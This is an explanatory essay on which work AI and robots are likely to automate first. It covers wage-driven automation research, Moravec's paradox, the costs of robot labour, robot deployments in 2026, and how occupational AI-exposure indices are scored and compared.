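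Acemoglu and Restrepo tested the theory on 500 groups of American workers, defined by education, age, sex, ethnicity and whether they were born in the country. They estimated how much of the fall in labour's share of each industry's income came from robots, specialised software and other dedicated machinery. They then divided that fall among the groups according to who had done the industry's routine jobs in 1980. Groups in the middle and lower middle of the wage distribution had lost 15 to 20 percent of their tasks by 2016, while those with postgraduate degrees had lost few.

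When a group lost 10 percentage points more of its tasks than another, its average pay fell by about 19 percent relative to the other group. Within groups, the lowest-paid 40 percent lost roughly 15 to 17 percent. Losses at the 99th percentile were about the same as at the bottom, and they were largest between about the 70th and 95th percentiles. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute these larger losses to the disappearance of jobs that had paid these workers unusually well. Losing those jobs lowered the group's average pay by an extra 3.7 percent for every 10 percent of tasks lost, which implies that they had paid about 37 percent more than the group's usual jobs. Adjusting for the higher pay that some jobs offer because they are unpleasant reduces this figure to 28 percent, and Acemoglu and Restrepo's overall estimate is about 35 percent.

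They also identified high-rent jobs more directly, using pay gaps between industries and occupations, how much people lost when they were laid off, and how rarely people quit. Exposed groups had moved out of those jobs more than other groups had.

When the estimates are scaled up to the whole economy, automation accounts for 52 percent of the growth in pay inequality between groups since 1980, and lost rents account for 10 of those 52 percentage points. Automation's cost savings would have raised productivity by 3 percent over the same period, but the loss of high-rent jobs cancelled 60 to 90 percent of that gain.

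This is probably the best evidence that high pay in itself attracts automation, because it compares better- and worse-paid jobs held by the same kind of worker. But "expensive" here means expensive for that kind of worker. A unionised factory job that pays 35 percent above the going rate is an attractive target, even though it pays far less than a law firm. The method also assumes that firms automated only routine tasks, so it can't show whether high pay draws automation into legal or medical work. Licensing complicates this further, because a rule that raises a profession's pay may also bar unlicensed people and software from doing the work.

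### What inventors build

In these models, firms choose among machines that already exist. But developers also choose what to build, and they have more reason to build the tools that would save customers the most money. If this effect, called induced innovation, is real, then high labour costs affect the order of automation by influencing both which tools developers build and which firms buy them.

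Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *Induced Automation Innovation*, used machinery patents from 1997 to 2011 to test whether higher wages lead firms to invent more automation machinery. They identified the categories of machinery related to automation by searching patent texts for terms such as "robot", "numerical control" and "labor". For each of 3,236 firms, they estimated the wages its customers paid, based on the countries where the firm had protected its inventions before 1995. This lets them compare firms from the same country that sell to different places. If wages rise in France, a German firm that sells mostly to France has more reason to invent labour-saving machines than a German firm that sells mostly to Japan.

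Firms filed 2 to 5 percent more automation patents about two years after the pay of their customers' low-skilled workers (those without a high-school diploma) rose by 1 percent. Their other machinery patents hardly changed, so a general boom in demand for machines is unlikely to explain the result.

Higher minimum wages in customers' countries also led to more automation patents, though the effect was weaker and less certain when Hémous and colleagues used only foreign minimum wages. Between 2003 and 2005, Germany's Hartz reforms made low-skilled labour cheaper by cutting long-term unemployment benefits and loosening the rules on temporary work. Afterwards, foreign firms that relied more on the German market produced fewer automation patents than firms that relied on it less.

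Early differences can also grow, because firms build on each other's inventions. In a simulation, Hémous and colleagues cut the extra pay of high-skilled over low-skilled workers by 10 percent from 1995 to 2009. Automation's share of machinery patents rose by 4.3 percentage points, and more than half of that rise came from firms building on each other's inventions.

Higher pay for graduates reduced automation patents by about as much as higher low-skilled pay increased them. AlphaGalileo's *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*, a press summary of the study, explains that installing and running the machines often takes highly qualified people, so their wages are part of the cost of automating. If developers simply targeted the most expensive workers, higher graduate pay should have increased patents.

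The result covers machine tools, handling equipment and textile and paper machines, which mostly replace people without degrees. AI software may be different, because it does graduates' work but also needs graduates to set it up and check it. A rise in their pay would then increase both the saving from automation and its cost, and the net effect is unclear. According to the press summary, the researchers want more work on this question.

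The study also measures hourly labour costs rather than the wage bill. Hémous and colleagues chose this measure because firms with more low-skilled workers also buy more ordinary machinery. Their findings show that inventors respond to the price of labour, but not that they also target the work that takes the most hours, even though higher volume makes automation more profitable for the buyer.

### Why the best-paid jobs may not go first

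The step from "expensive labour" to "the best-paid jobs" depends on why a job pays well. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model covers several of the possible reasons, and Feng and Graetz's covers training:

| Why an hour of work costs more | Effect on the case for automating it |
|---|---|
| The task takes a long time to learn | Stronger, if it is no harder for a machine |
| The job pays a rent | Stronger |
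| The work is unpleasant or dangerous | Stronger |
| The worker gets more done in an hour | None, because each unit of work costs the same |
| The task is hard for people and machines alike | Depends on whether the extra pay exceeds the machine's extra cost |

Top professionals are probably paid well for most of these reasons at once. A senior lawyer has trained for years and may earn more because licensing limits competition, both of which make the work a better target for automation. But the lawyer also gets more done than a junior would, and the work may be harder to automate.

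This is why the best-paid workers do well in most of these models. In Feng and Graetz's, they do the tasks that cost the most to do by machine. Acemoglu and Loebbing find something similar when they simulate AI. They first simulate a repeat of the 79 percent fall in equipment costs between 1980 and 2016. They then model AI as an improvement only in the tasks that machines had not yet taken over, scaled to give the same total gain in output. Compared with the general fall in costs, AI hurts low-paid workers more and benefits the highest-paid more. Automation reaches further down the pay scale, while the highest-paid keep their tasks and gain because the rest of the economy produces more of what their work depends on.

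In the simulation, machines stay strongest where they were strongest in the past, mainly in clerical and factory work, and AI spreads from there towards both ends of the pay scale. This is a weakness in a forecast, because much of the work at the bottom is cleaning, cooking and caring, which a language model can't do. Today's AI probably reaches further up the scale than down it, so the simulation probably exaggerates the harm to the lowest-paid and the safety of people near the top.

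In Acemoglu and Loebbing's theory, automation spreads to the most complex tasks if machines' advantage, even over the most skilled people, is greater in those tasks than in the simplest ones. The American data up to 2016 don't fit that case. Language models may come closer to it than earlier machines did, since they can draft a legal brief but can't clean a room. If they do, well-paid work would be automated early mainly because of what the machines are good at, with high wages adding to the incentive.

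Even among office jobs, a higher wage determines which job is automated first only when the costs of automating them are similar. Suppose a lawyer costs $150 an hour and a paralegal $40, and ignore how many hours of each a firm buys. Automating an hour of the lawyer's work saves more unless it costs at least $110 more than automating an hour of the paralegal's. The computing for either is likely to cost far less than that, so the difference would have to come almost entirely from the AI's mistakes in the lawyer's work and from paying someone qualified to catch them.

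## Why is physical work harder to automate than office work?

An employer can almost ignore computing costs when deciding whether to automate a lawyer's or paralegal's work, but a cleaning company that wants to automate has to buy a machine for every site and may not find one that can do the job.

Most people can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but they can easily pick out every cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but didn't match people at recognizing cats until the 2010s. Erdil (2024) uses this example to introduce the paradox in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. Researchers attribute the paradox to evolution, a shortage of data or the cost of hardware, and all three probably play a part.

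### Skills that evolution improved

Moravec thought that older human skills would be harder to copy, because natural selection has had longer to improve them. Erdil, then at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, thinks age alone can't explain which skills are hard to copy, because basic communication is old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds a second condition, that getting better at the skill must have helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Abstract reasoning is too new, and communicating well did an animal little good while others of its species communicated badly.

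His argument depends on comparing brains with AI models. He estimates that a brain performs between 10^14 and 10^16 operations a second, which adds up to between 10^23 and 10^25 by the age of 30. The leading AI systems of 2024 were trained with at least as much computing and far more data. If they still did worse at some tasks, the brain must have better ways of learning them. Evolution could have improved the brain's design, the way it learns, and the eyes and ears that send it information. It couldn't have stored finished skills in our genes, because the brain has about 100 trillion connections and the whole genome would fit in less than a gigabyte.

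This also explains why the paradox seems strange. Long selection for a skill makes nearly everyone good at it, and people call a task easy when nearly everyone can do it. Mathematics seems hard because the best mathematicians are so much better than everyone else. Erdil draws from this a rule of thumb that the bigger the gap between a typical person and the best, given equal training, the sooner AI should take over the task.

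In December 2024 he expected early automation of software engineering, the reasoning parts of mathematics and science, art that doesn't depend on skilled movement (such as novels and music), and much of the senior management work that people can do remotely. He thought AI would make managers more productive without replacing them, because there are social and legal reasons to keep humans in those jobs. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to take longer to automate. Two years later, AI is much better at programming than at plumbing. This fits the theory, although the gap was already visible when he wrote.

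One commenter on the essay denied that there was any paradox. He argued that walking and using our hands seem easy only because nobody remembers learning them in the first years of life. Another replied that an ordinary childhood makes nearly everyone good at these things, while the same effort at chess would leave people with very different levels of skill. The first commenter pointed to Olympic gymnasts, whom hardly anyone could match with any amount of training. The second answered that gymnastics isn't an ancient activity like walking and running. The fastest marathon took about two hours, and a random 30-year-old might walk the distance in nine. With 4.5 times as long to think as the best chess players, the same person would still lose to them.

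The marathon comparison is weaker than it looks, because Erdil's rule assumes equal training and a record-holder has trained far more than a random 30-year-old. Driving is a bigger problem for the rule. It is mostly perception and movement, and most adults learn to do it reasonably well, so by the rule it should be among the last jobs to be automated. Yet driverless taxis already carry the public in several American cities.

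### The shortage of robot data

Differences in data may explain why driving came early. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view everything used to train a large model. Training a robot instead requires video paired with the commands sent to its motors. The largest such collection he knew of held about one year's worth, which many people and robots had taken a little under a year to gather. At that rate, collecting as much data for robots as chatbots are trained on would take about 100,000 years.

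People usually gather training data for robots by repeatedly steering a robot through a task, such as folding a towel. Simulation is faster and works well for robots that fly or walk. It works badly for handling objects, because friction and tiny changes of shape decide whether a grip holds, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software can't yet recover exact finger movements from flat images. Driving is easier to automate than handling objects because a car's main task is to avoid contact.

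Rodney Brooks, who has founded several robot companies, adds in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that video leaves out touch. He describes a laboratory experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds, but took about four times as long with her fingertips anaesthetised. Engineers could record and transmit speech and pictures long before they trained AI on them, but they have no comparable way to record touch. One reader replied that language models had learned language without ever seeing the things that words refer to, so robots might learn dexterity without touch. But Brooks's example of finding the right object in a bag by feel seems hard to learn without touch.

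Manufacturers have since added touch sensors. *Introducing Helix 02*, which describes a control system from the Californian robot maker Figure, lists fingertip sensors and palm cameras among the system's inputs. 1X's home robot NEO has hands that sense touch and control their force, but *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) notes that it still lacks the reliable autonomy needed for everyday chores.

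The companies are also trying to close the data gap with recordings of people. Figure's *Project Go-Big*, announced in September 2025, was a plan to train robots on video of people doing chores, filmed from their own viewpoint. By September 2026 the company was collecting about 35 minutes of human recordings every second, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese news report. At that rate, which is 2,100 years of recordings per year, Figure would reach Goldberg's 100,000 years in about 48 years. But the recordings are of human bodies, so they help only if the skills transfer to a robot.

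Figure's test of that transfer is the best evidence on the optimists' side. *π0.5* (2025), from Physical Intelligence, which also builds general-purpose robot models, describes the biggest challenge in robotics as doing even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects. Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in robots that had learned to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels in other places. Tidying counted as a success only if the robot put away all 13 to 15 toys, and a single safety intervention by a person meant failure. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots succeeded in 56 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for a version without the training on human recordings. The two versions were otherwise the same, so the recordings almost certainly made the difference.

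The robots were still slow. In one video, folding four towels took more than five minutes, as 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reported.

### An exposure index built on the paradox

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, turned Erdil's argument into scores for American occupations. He wanted an index that wouldn't go out of date with each new model, so he asked what makes a task easy for AI in general. Three language models rated more than 19,000 tasks from the Labor Department's database on four points, each from 0 to 2:

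- V, how much people differ in how well they do the task
- D, how much digital data about the task exists
- K, how little it depends on know-how that people can't put into words
- A, how little advantage the human brain has over AI in learning it

The score for a job is then

exposure = Σ w × (V + D + K + A) ÷ 4 ÷ Σ w

where the sums run over the job's tasks, and w is 2 for tasks central to the job and 1 for the others.

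Management, science and technical jobs scored as the most exposed, and maintenance, farming and construction as the least. The highest-scoring occupations included online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers. The lowest included riggers, power-line repairers and quarry workers who split rock. Exposure mostly rose with pay, except for K, because better-paid jobs depend more on know-how that is hard to put into words.

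Schaal's scores correlate at 0.72 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, who asked whether GPT-4 could halve the time a task takes. They tend in the opposite direction from Frey and Osborne's 2013 automation probabilities. Schaal takes the agreement with Eloundou as support for using language models as raters. That agreement is weaker support for the theory, since raters who know which jobs people expect AI to do might give similar answers to almost any question about automation.

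The results also match Erdil's predictions, but Schaal built the index from Erdil's ideas and used software work as an example in his instructions to the models. No people checked the models' ratings. One of the three models rated only about 60 percent of the tasks and gave high scores to any job called a technician, which is probably why pharmacy technicians came fifth from the top.

None of the four points concerns the price of a machine, so two jobs with the same score can cost very different amounts to automate if one needs only software and the other needs a robot.

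### What an hour of robot work costs

Once a company has trained a model, it can run a million copies on rented computers. The software that controls a robot is just as easy to copy, but someone has to build each body, repair it and keep it from hurting people. Its hourly cost is

cost per robot-hour = (price ÷ years of use + yearly maintenance) ÷ hours worked a year + supervisor's hourly cost ÷ robots per supervisor

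Dividing this by the robot's speed relative to a person gives the cost of the work a person would do in an hour.

Suppose a robot costs $50,000, lasts three years and needs maintenance worth 20 percent of its price each year. Buying and maintaining it costs $26,667 a year, or $6.67 an hour if it works 4,000 hours a year, about two full-time shifts. A supervisor who costs $30 an hour and watches five robots adds $6, bringing the total to $12.67. If the robot works at half human speed, it costs $25.33 to do what a person does in an hour. At 90 percent of human speed, it costs $14.07. Ignoring mistakes, the robot saves money only if the worker's wage is above these break-even figures, so a rise in manual pay would make robots cheaper than workers for more jobs.

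| What changes | Cost per robot-hour | Cost per human-hour of output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (half human speed) | $12.67 | $25.33 |
| Speed rises to 90 percent | $12.67 | $14.07 |
| Price falls to $12,500 | $7.67 | $15.33 |
| Robot works only 1,000 hours a year | $32.67 | $65.33 |
| One supervisor per robot | $36.67 | $73.33 |

The third row uses a fourfold fall in price, which is about the most Brooks expects. He thinks today's machines might be four times as large as they need to be for the loads people lift (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), and that robots won't get exponentially cheaper as computing has. Whether he is right matters little in this example, because raising the speed from 50 to 90 percent saves slightly more than cutting the price by three quarters, and a robot that needs its own supervisor is too expensive to use even if the machine itself is very cheap.

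Failures add to the cost. Suppose a worker costs $25 an hour and redoes whatever the robot gets wrong. At half the worker's speed and a 56 percent success rate, an hour's worth of the worker's output costs $25.33 for the robot plus $11 for redoing the 44 percent that failed, or $36.33. At 90 percent speed and 97 percent success, it costs $14.82. These figures leave out broken glasses and the time it takes to notice failures.

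Some reported figures are near the better end of that range or beyond it, but they come from companies describing their own machines at a single task. *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (Xinhua, 2026), a report from China's state news agency, describes Aitu's robots, which separate pieces of fabric for sewing. Aitu reports a 97 percent success rate for one product category and one type of fabric, and estimates that a robot pays for itself in about 18 months. The $50,000 robot in the example would replace $25-an-hour labour and pay for itself in about eleven months at 90 percent speed. At half speed it would take just over three years, which is longer than the robot lasts.

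The G2, another robot in the same report, taps holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker. At that speed, roughly 140 percent of the worker's, the cost in the example would fall to about $9. In a separate trial at an electronics manufacturer, a G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error.

Homes are much less favourable. NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month, according to Mielnik's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026). A household that got two hours of work a day from it would pay about $8 an hour, or $17 for each human-hour of output if it worked at half speed. That might be worth paying. But NEO can't yet work fully on its own. In October an operator in a virtual-reality headset still controlled it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*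 (2026). If the operator guides every movement, a person is still doing the work from somewhere else. Presumably 1X expects operators to step in less as the robot learns.

Safety adds costs that the formula leaves out. Most humanoids (robots with a roughly human shape) balance using powerful motors, and a falling robot can swing a metal leg very fast. Brooks points out that a robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass and puts about eight times the energy into the same movement, so the apparent safety of small robots is little evidence that full-sized ones are safe. He advises staying at least three metres from a full-sized humanoid while it walks. Factories normally fence robots off, but a nursing home can't. A reply under the essay, apparently from the robot maker Agility Robotics, gave 24 months as a conservative estimate of the time until a humanoid can work safely in industry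 without such a fence.

### Robots at work in 2026

The factory robots that work best do one narrow job at a fixed station. Aitu's general manager told Xinhua that its robots can perform individual processes well but can't run a whole production flow without people. The Chinese government wants the country to be able to deploy humanoids and similar robots on the scale of 10,000 by the end of the year. Even if all of them worked, that would be a tiny number compared with China's manufacturing workforce.

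Carmakers outside China are at an earlier stage. BMW has tried Figure's robot at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where the robot moves parts from containers into trolleys. A BMW logistics executive said that such robots are "still slower than humans", though improving quickly, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). The investor-research site Sacra puts the number of newer Figure robots at the plant at 40 in its profile *figure ai*. Mercedes is testing humanoids for sorting and handling parts, and Hyundai plans to have robots organise parts for its assembly workers.

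A cheaper machine without legs might do the same work as a humanoid robot. Ben Armstrong, who directs the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Industrial Performance Center, told the *New York Times* that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". General Motors is trying robots with arms and hands but no legs. The case for humanoids is that one design could do many jobs, which would spread the engineering cost, a factor Svanberg and colleagues found very important for computer vision. A plant that already has conveyors and welding arms has less to gain from that flexibility than a small workshop or a home.

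Warehouses have gone furthest with specialised machines. Robots made by Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, had sorted more than 100 million packages by 2025, collecting 22 years' worth of robot data in four years. They drop a package a few times an hour, and a person then helps. Goldberg proposes to address the data gap by putting such robots to work now, using conventional engineering to make them reliable, and having them collect data they could use to learn related skills.

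Driverless taxis are the clearest case of AI doing a physical job at scale. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was running them in 14 cities by September (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October, it added nearly 250 square miles to its coverage across five areas within a week (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). According to regulators' figures, its cars completed 1,528,823 rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day, but drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Empty miles raise the cost of each ride much as slowness raises the cost of a robot's output, although taxis with drivers also travel empty between fares.

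The cars still depend on people. Brooks's mid-2026 review of his own forecasts, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, describes three groups: agents who talk to passengers, remote staff who can direct a stuck car, and gig workers who shut doors that passengers leave open. Waymo also pulled back from freeways in May after several safety incidents. If each remote worker looks after many cars, the labour cost per ride may still be small, as in the robot formula when one supervisor watches many machines.

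Taxi driving was an attractive target for automation, even though other work is better paid, because the same service can be sold millions of times and driving doesn't require dexterous handling of objects. Hourly pay alone would not predict that companies would target it before better-paid work, but ease of automation and a large total wage bill would.

### How soon might this change?

Optimists expect the shortage of data to end quickly. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, called making humanoids useful a "few-years-away problem", Scientific American reported. He and Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is building a humanoid, think that training on large amounts of data will enable robots to perform surgery and replace factory workers, according to The Robot Report.

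Brooks wrote in September 2025 that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Aitu's estimate of an 18-month payback suggests that he may be wrong, if it holds up outside trials. But Brooks also predicts that the word "humanoid" will come to cover machines with wheels, grippers and one specialised job. The fabric robots already do one specialised job, so a profit from them might not disprove his forecast.

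His claims about homes were better supported. In mid-2026 he wrote that no laboratory had shown a robot that could get around almost any American home, and that the homes in company videos were film sets with wide, clear walkways. A few weeks later Figure tested its robots in real houses, which partly answers his criticism. But Figure chose the chores, rented the houses and set out the objects, and the robots still failed 44 percent of the time. He also knows of no reliable demonstration of a robot helping an old person get out of bed, wash or use the toilet. In his *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he estimates that new research ideas usually take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration.

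All of these people have a financial interest in the debate. Nvidia sells chips used to train robots, Brooks's current company makes wheeled robots, and Goldberg's makes package sorters. Goldberg's position is the most useful for forecasting because he concedes points to both sides. He accepts that general-purpose robots trained mostly on data will eventually arrive and prevail, and doubts only that investors will wait long enough. His argument also implies that robots will first take over repetitive jobs where the objects vary but the surroundings don't, then spread to similar jobs.

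### Skilled hands and working in person

Many jobs that people do in person need little dexterity. Erdil gives teachers and pharmacists as examples, and contrasts them with plumbers, mechanics and surgeons. A pharmacist mostly has to know which drugs are safe together and explain how to take them, and software can do much of that without a body. A plumber may have to loosen a corroded joint behind a wall by feel, in a house that no robot has seen before, which takes dexterity that robots lack.

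Teaching needs a person in the room for other reasons. Software can plan lessons, explain fractions and mark homework, but someone has to look after thirty children, and pupils may work harder for an adult they know. These barriers to automation depend more on what parents and schools will accept than on what machines can do, so they could ease without progress in robotics, or last long after software explains lessons better than most teachers.

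The most expensive labour is not always automated first. A surgeon's time costs far more than a sewing-machine operator's, so a robot surgeon would save much more per hour, but robots that work unaided have reached sewing lines before operating theatres. Surgeons work on soft tissue that differs from patient to patient. Goldberg's point about simulation applies especially to surgery, where small errors in modelling how soft material moves matter most. A robot that drops a package a few times an hour is still worth having in a depot, but a surgical robot would have to be far more reliable before the saving on the surgeon's pay mattered. AI can already start on the surgeon's notes, letters and scan reports, which involve no physical work.

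## Which occupations do exposure measures put first?

Researchers score each occupation's exposure by separating the tasks software can take on, such as a surgeon's notes, letters and scan reports, from those it can't, such as the operations. Most recent scores place office work well above manual work, as the usual argument predicts. But telephone operators and data entry clerks, at the top of the ranking, score about twice as high as lawyers and chief executives, who are paid more.

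### Scoring one task

Many of today's scores build on *GPTs are GPTs*, which an OpenAI-led team including Eloundou and Manning released in 2023 and published in *Science* in 2024. For each task in the Labor Department's database, human raters and GPT-4 each judged whether a language model would at least halve the time a worker needs without making the result worse.

Suppose a paralegal needs an hour to draft a letter to a witness. The rater first asks whether an ordinary chatbot would let the paralegal finish an equally good letter in half an hour. If so, the task gets the label E1, for direct exposure. Perhaps it wouldn't, because the letter draws on case files that the chatbot can't open. The rater then asks whether extra software built around the model, such as a tool that searches the firm's files, would make the difference. If so, the label is E2. The label E3 covers tasks that also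 need the software to understand images, and E0 covers everything else. The scores are then

task score = 1 for E1, δ for E2 or E3, 0 for E0

job score = average of the task scores

In their preferred version, Eloundou and colleagues set δ to ½, so the letter adds 1, ½ or 0 to the paralegal's total, depending on its label.

The cut-off at half the time makes the score coarse. A letter that takes 60 minutes scores 1 if AI cuts the time to 30 minutes, but 0 if AI cuts it only to 35. The score also can't separate automation from augmentation, because a letter that AI writes on its own scores 1, the same as a letter on which the paralegal still spends half an hour.

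*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet et al., 2026) lists the resulting averages for 923 occupations. Oral surgeons score 0.036 because only one of their 14 tasks in the database earns any credit, and it earns half. Lawyers score 0.432 across 22 tasks, and paralegals 0.500 across 12.

### The top and bottom of the ranking

The ranking differs sharply from Frey and Osborne's forecast of 2013. Their figures are probabilities that a whole job can be automated, while the newer ones are shares of tasks, so only the order is comparable:

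| Occupation | Frey and Osborne | Eloundou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data entry clerks | 0.99 | 0.833 |
| Paralegals | 0.94 | 0.500 |
| Software developers | 0.04 | 0.868 |
| Writers and authors | 0.038 | 0.875 |
| Lawyers | 0.035 | 0.432 |

Software developers and writers moved from the bottom of exposure rankings to near the top, and data entry clerks stayed near the top. Lawyers and paralegals, whom Frey and Osborne put at opposite ends, now rank close together.

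Mathematicians have the highest score, 1.000. Proofreaders score 0.955, computer programmers 0.941 and telephone operators 0.906. Dishwashers, hotel maids and janitors score zero. Among broad groups, computer and mathematical jobs average 0.741, office support 0.602, business and finance 0.524, legal work 0.485 and management 0.463. Construction has the lowest average, 0.069. Office support jobs score well above management jobs, although they pay far less.

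Some scores look odd. Subway operators score 0.417, almost as high as lawyers, and paediatric surgeons score 0.361, ten times as high as oral surgeons. The two kinds of surgeon probably don't differ that much in how much paperwork they do, but the database lists their tasks separately, and a list that mentions more record-keeping produces a higher score. A gap between two similar jobs may therefore reflect how someone wrote the lists.

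The scores are also old. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out that they measure what was technically feasible with a language model in early 2023. Economists still use them to study employment in 2026, partly because the scoring was not designed to be repeated.

### Newer measures

*Generative AI and Jobs*, a worldwide index published in 2025 by the United Nations' International Labour Organization, uses a survey of workers, expert review and AI ratings to sort occupations into four grades of exposure. About one worker in four worldwide has a job with some exposure, and 3.3 percent are in the highest grade, which consists largely of clerical work.

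Microsoft's applicability score, which Tomlinson and colleagues introduced in *Working with AI* (2025), is based on conversations with the company's Copilot assistant. The researchers matched the conversations to work activities, such as gathering information or explaining rules. An activity raises a job's score if the AI handled it successfully and covered at least a moderate part of it. The first version ranked interpreters and translators highest. Anyone who asks Copilot for a translation adds to their score, so the ranking doesn't show that interpreters were using Copilot themselves.

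In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* to accompany its employment projections for 2025–35. It combined five existing measures, three theoretical and two based on records of conversations with Claude and Copilot. BLS ranked each occupation on each measure by the share of occupations that scored lower, then took the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two usage ranks. For example, a job that ranks above 90, 80 and 60 percent of occupations on the theoretical measures and above 70 and 50 percent on the usage measures gets the pair 0.80 and 0.60. A clustering algorithm then grouped occupations with similar pairs into low, moderate, high and very high exposure.

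Combining five measures should cancel out some of their individual errors, but three of the five rely on the same rubric and share any mistakes in it. One is Eloundou and colleagues' own theoretical measure. For another theoretical measure, researchers had GPT-3.5 apply the same rubric. The third, Anthropic's Claude measure, counts a task only if Eloundou and colleagues' ratings make it feasible for AI. The categories are also relative, so none of them would change if AI became twice as useful in every job.

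BLS keeps the categories separate from its projections, so it doesn't necessarily expect fewer jobs by 2035 in occupations rated "very high" or consider those rated "low" safe. The bureau describes any effect of AI on employment as highly uncertain.

### Do better-paid jobs score higher?

Better-paid jobs tend to have higher exposure scores, but the link is loose. Frank and colleagues compared Eloundou and colleagues' scores with average pay in 767 occupations that employ 130.6 million Americans. The correlation between exposure and the logarithm of pay was 0.417, so exposure accounts for about 17 percent of the variation in log pay. Giving more weight to occupations with more workers raises the correlation to 0.485.

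Pay rises with exposure only up to the middle of the scale (the figures are in 2015 dollars):

| Exposure score | Occupations | Median pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 165 | $38,575 |
| 0.1–0.2 | 94 | $39,449 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 95 | $44,003 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 87 | $55,411 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 132 | $75,302 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 121 | $70,271 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 38 | $51,503 |
| 0.7–1.0 | 35 | $54,510 |

The most exposed occupations pay only a little more than the median of $50,070 for all 767 occupations. Average exposure rises from 0.182 in the lowest-paid tenth of occupations to 0.501 in the second-highest-paid tenth, then falls to 0.446 in the highest-paid tenth.

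Pay and exposure don't always rise together. Oral surgeons and prosthodontists, the dentists who fit crowns and dentures, are among the best-paid workers in the country but score close to zero (0.045 for prosthodontists). Airline pilots, who are also well paid, score 0.346. Telemarketers (0.792), file clerks (0.763) and data entry clerks (0.833) earn little and score very high. General secretaries score 0.625, and legal, medical and executive secretaries score slightly more. Lawyers earn about three times as much as secretaries but score 0.432. If these scores are right and ease of automation sets the order, secretaries' work would be automated before lawyers' work.

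The link with pay also depends on the measure used. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, compared six measures with median salaries in 2022. Two were Eloundou and colleagues' separate rating of how far a language model could fully automate each task, and Steele and Cruz's own measure, based on what people used Claude and ChatGPT for in 2025. The other four predate ChatGPT. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) asked 2,000 people whether each of ten AI applications, such as reading comprehension and image recognition, could be used for each of 52 abilities that jobs require. Webb (2020) looked for overlap between the wording of AI patents and of job descriptions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2018) had people rate work activities on 23 criteria for machine learning. The last measure was Frey and Osborne's probabilities.

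| Measure | Link with salary | Two top-ranked jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Steele and Cruz | Positive | Data warehousing specialist, business intelligence analyst |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Positive | Telephone operator, telemarketer |
| Felten and colleagues | Positive, the strongest | Genetic counsellor, financial examiner |
| Webb | Positive | Wastewater treatment operator, civil engineering technician |
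| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | None | Mechanical drafter, mortician |
| Frey and Osborne | Negative | Telemarketer, insurance underwriter |

Four of the six measures show a positive link between exposure and pay, but they don't independently support the same ranking of occupations. Webb's measure agrees with the other three on pay but on almost nothing else, because it uses patents, and inventors patent physical and scientific tools more readily than chatbots. Felten and colleagues find the strongest link because their method treats verbal and explanatory skills as highly exposed, which puts attorneys and educators near the top. Even the measure from Eloundou and colleagues ranks two low-paid jobs at the top.

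Brynjolfsson and colleagues' criteria rate a task as less suitable for machines if mistakes would be serious. This roughly accounts for the expected cost of errors, which raises the break-even wage, and may partly explain why the link with pay disappears. The evidence is weak, though, because the measure also predates language models and its scores barely vary between jobs.

None of the six measures uses pay as an input, so a positive link between pay and exposure can show only that well-paid work contains more of what AI is good at, not that employers automate work because it is expensive. Steele and Cruz also averaged all the measures except Frey and Osborne's and found that the highest-paid jobs, mostly doctors and chief executives, fell near the middle for exposure. Healthcare professions most often combined above-median pay with below-median exposure, while office and administrative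 work combined lower pay with high exposure.

*Technology and Labor Markets*, a 2025 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, measures how two centuries of inventions affected different occupations and uses a model to project the effects of AI. It finds that technology raised demand for occupations with more education and higher pay during the twentieth century, and projects that AI will reverse this. The projection is about relative demand, so employment of graduates could still grow if employment of other workers grew faster. It is also a scenario that assumes AI will affect the jobs researchers now rate as exposed.

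### How much depends on the scoring rules

The weight δ can change which of two jobs ranks first. For example, a job with two directly exposed tasks, six that need extra software and two unexposed ones scores 0.2 if δ is 0, 0.5 if δ is ½ and 0.8 if δ is 1. A job with four directly exposed tasks and six unexposed ones scores 0.4 whatever δ is. The first job therefore ranks below the second when δ is 0 and above it when δ is ½, the standard setting.

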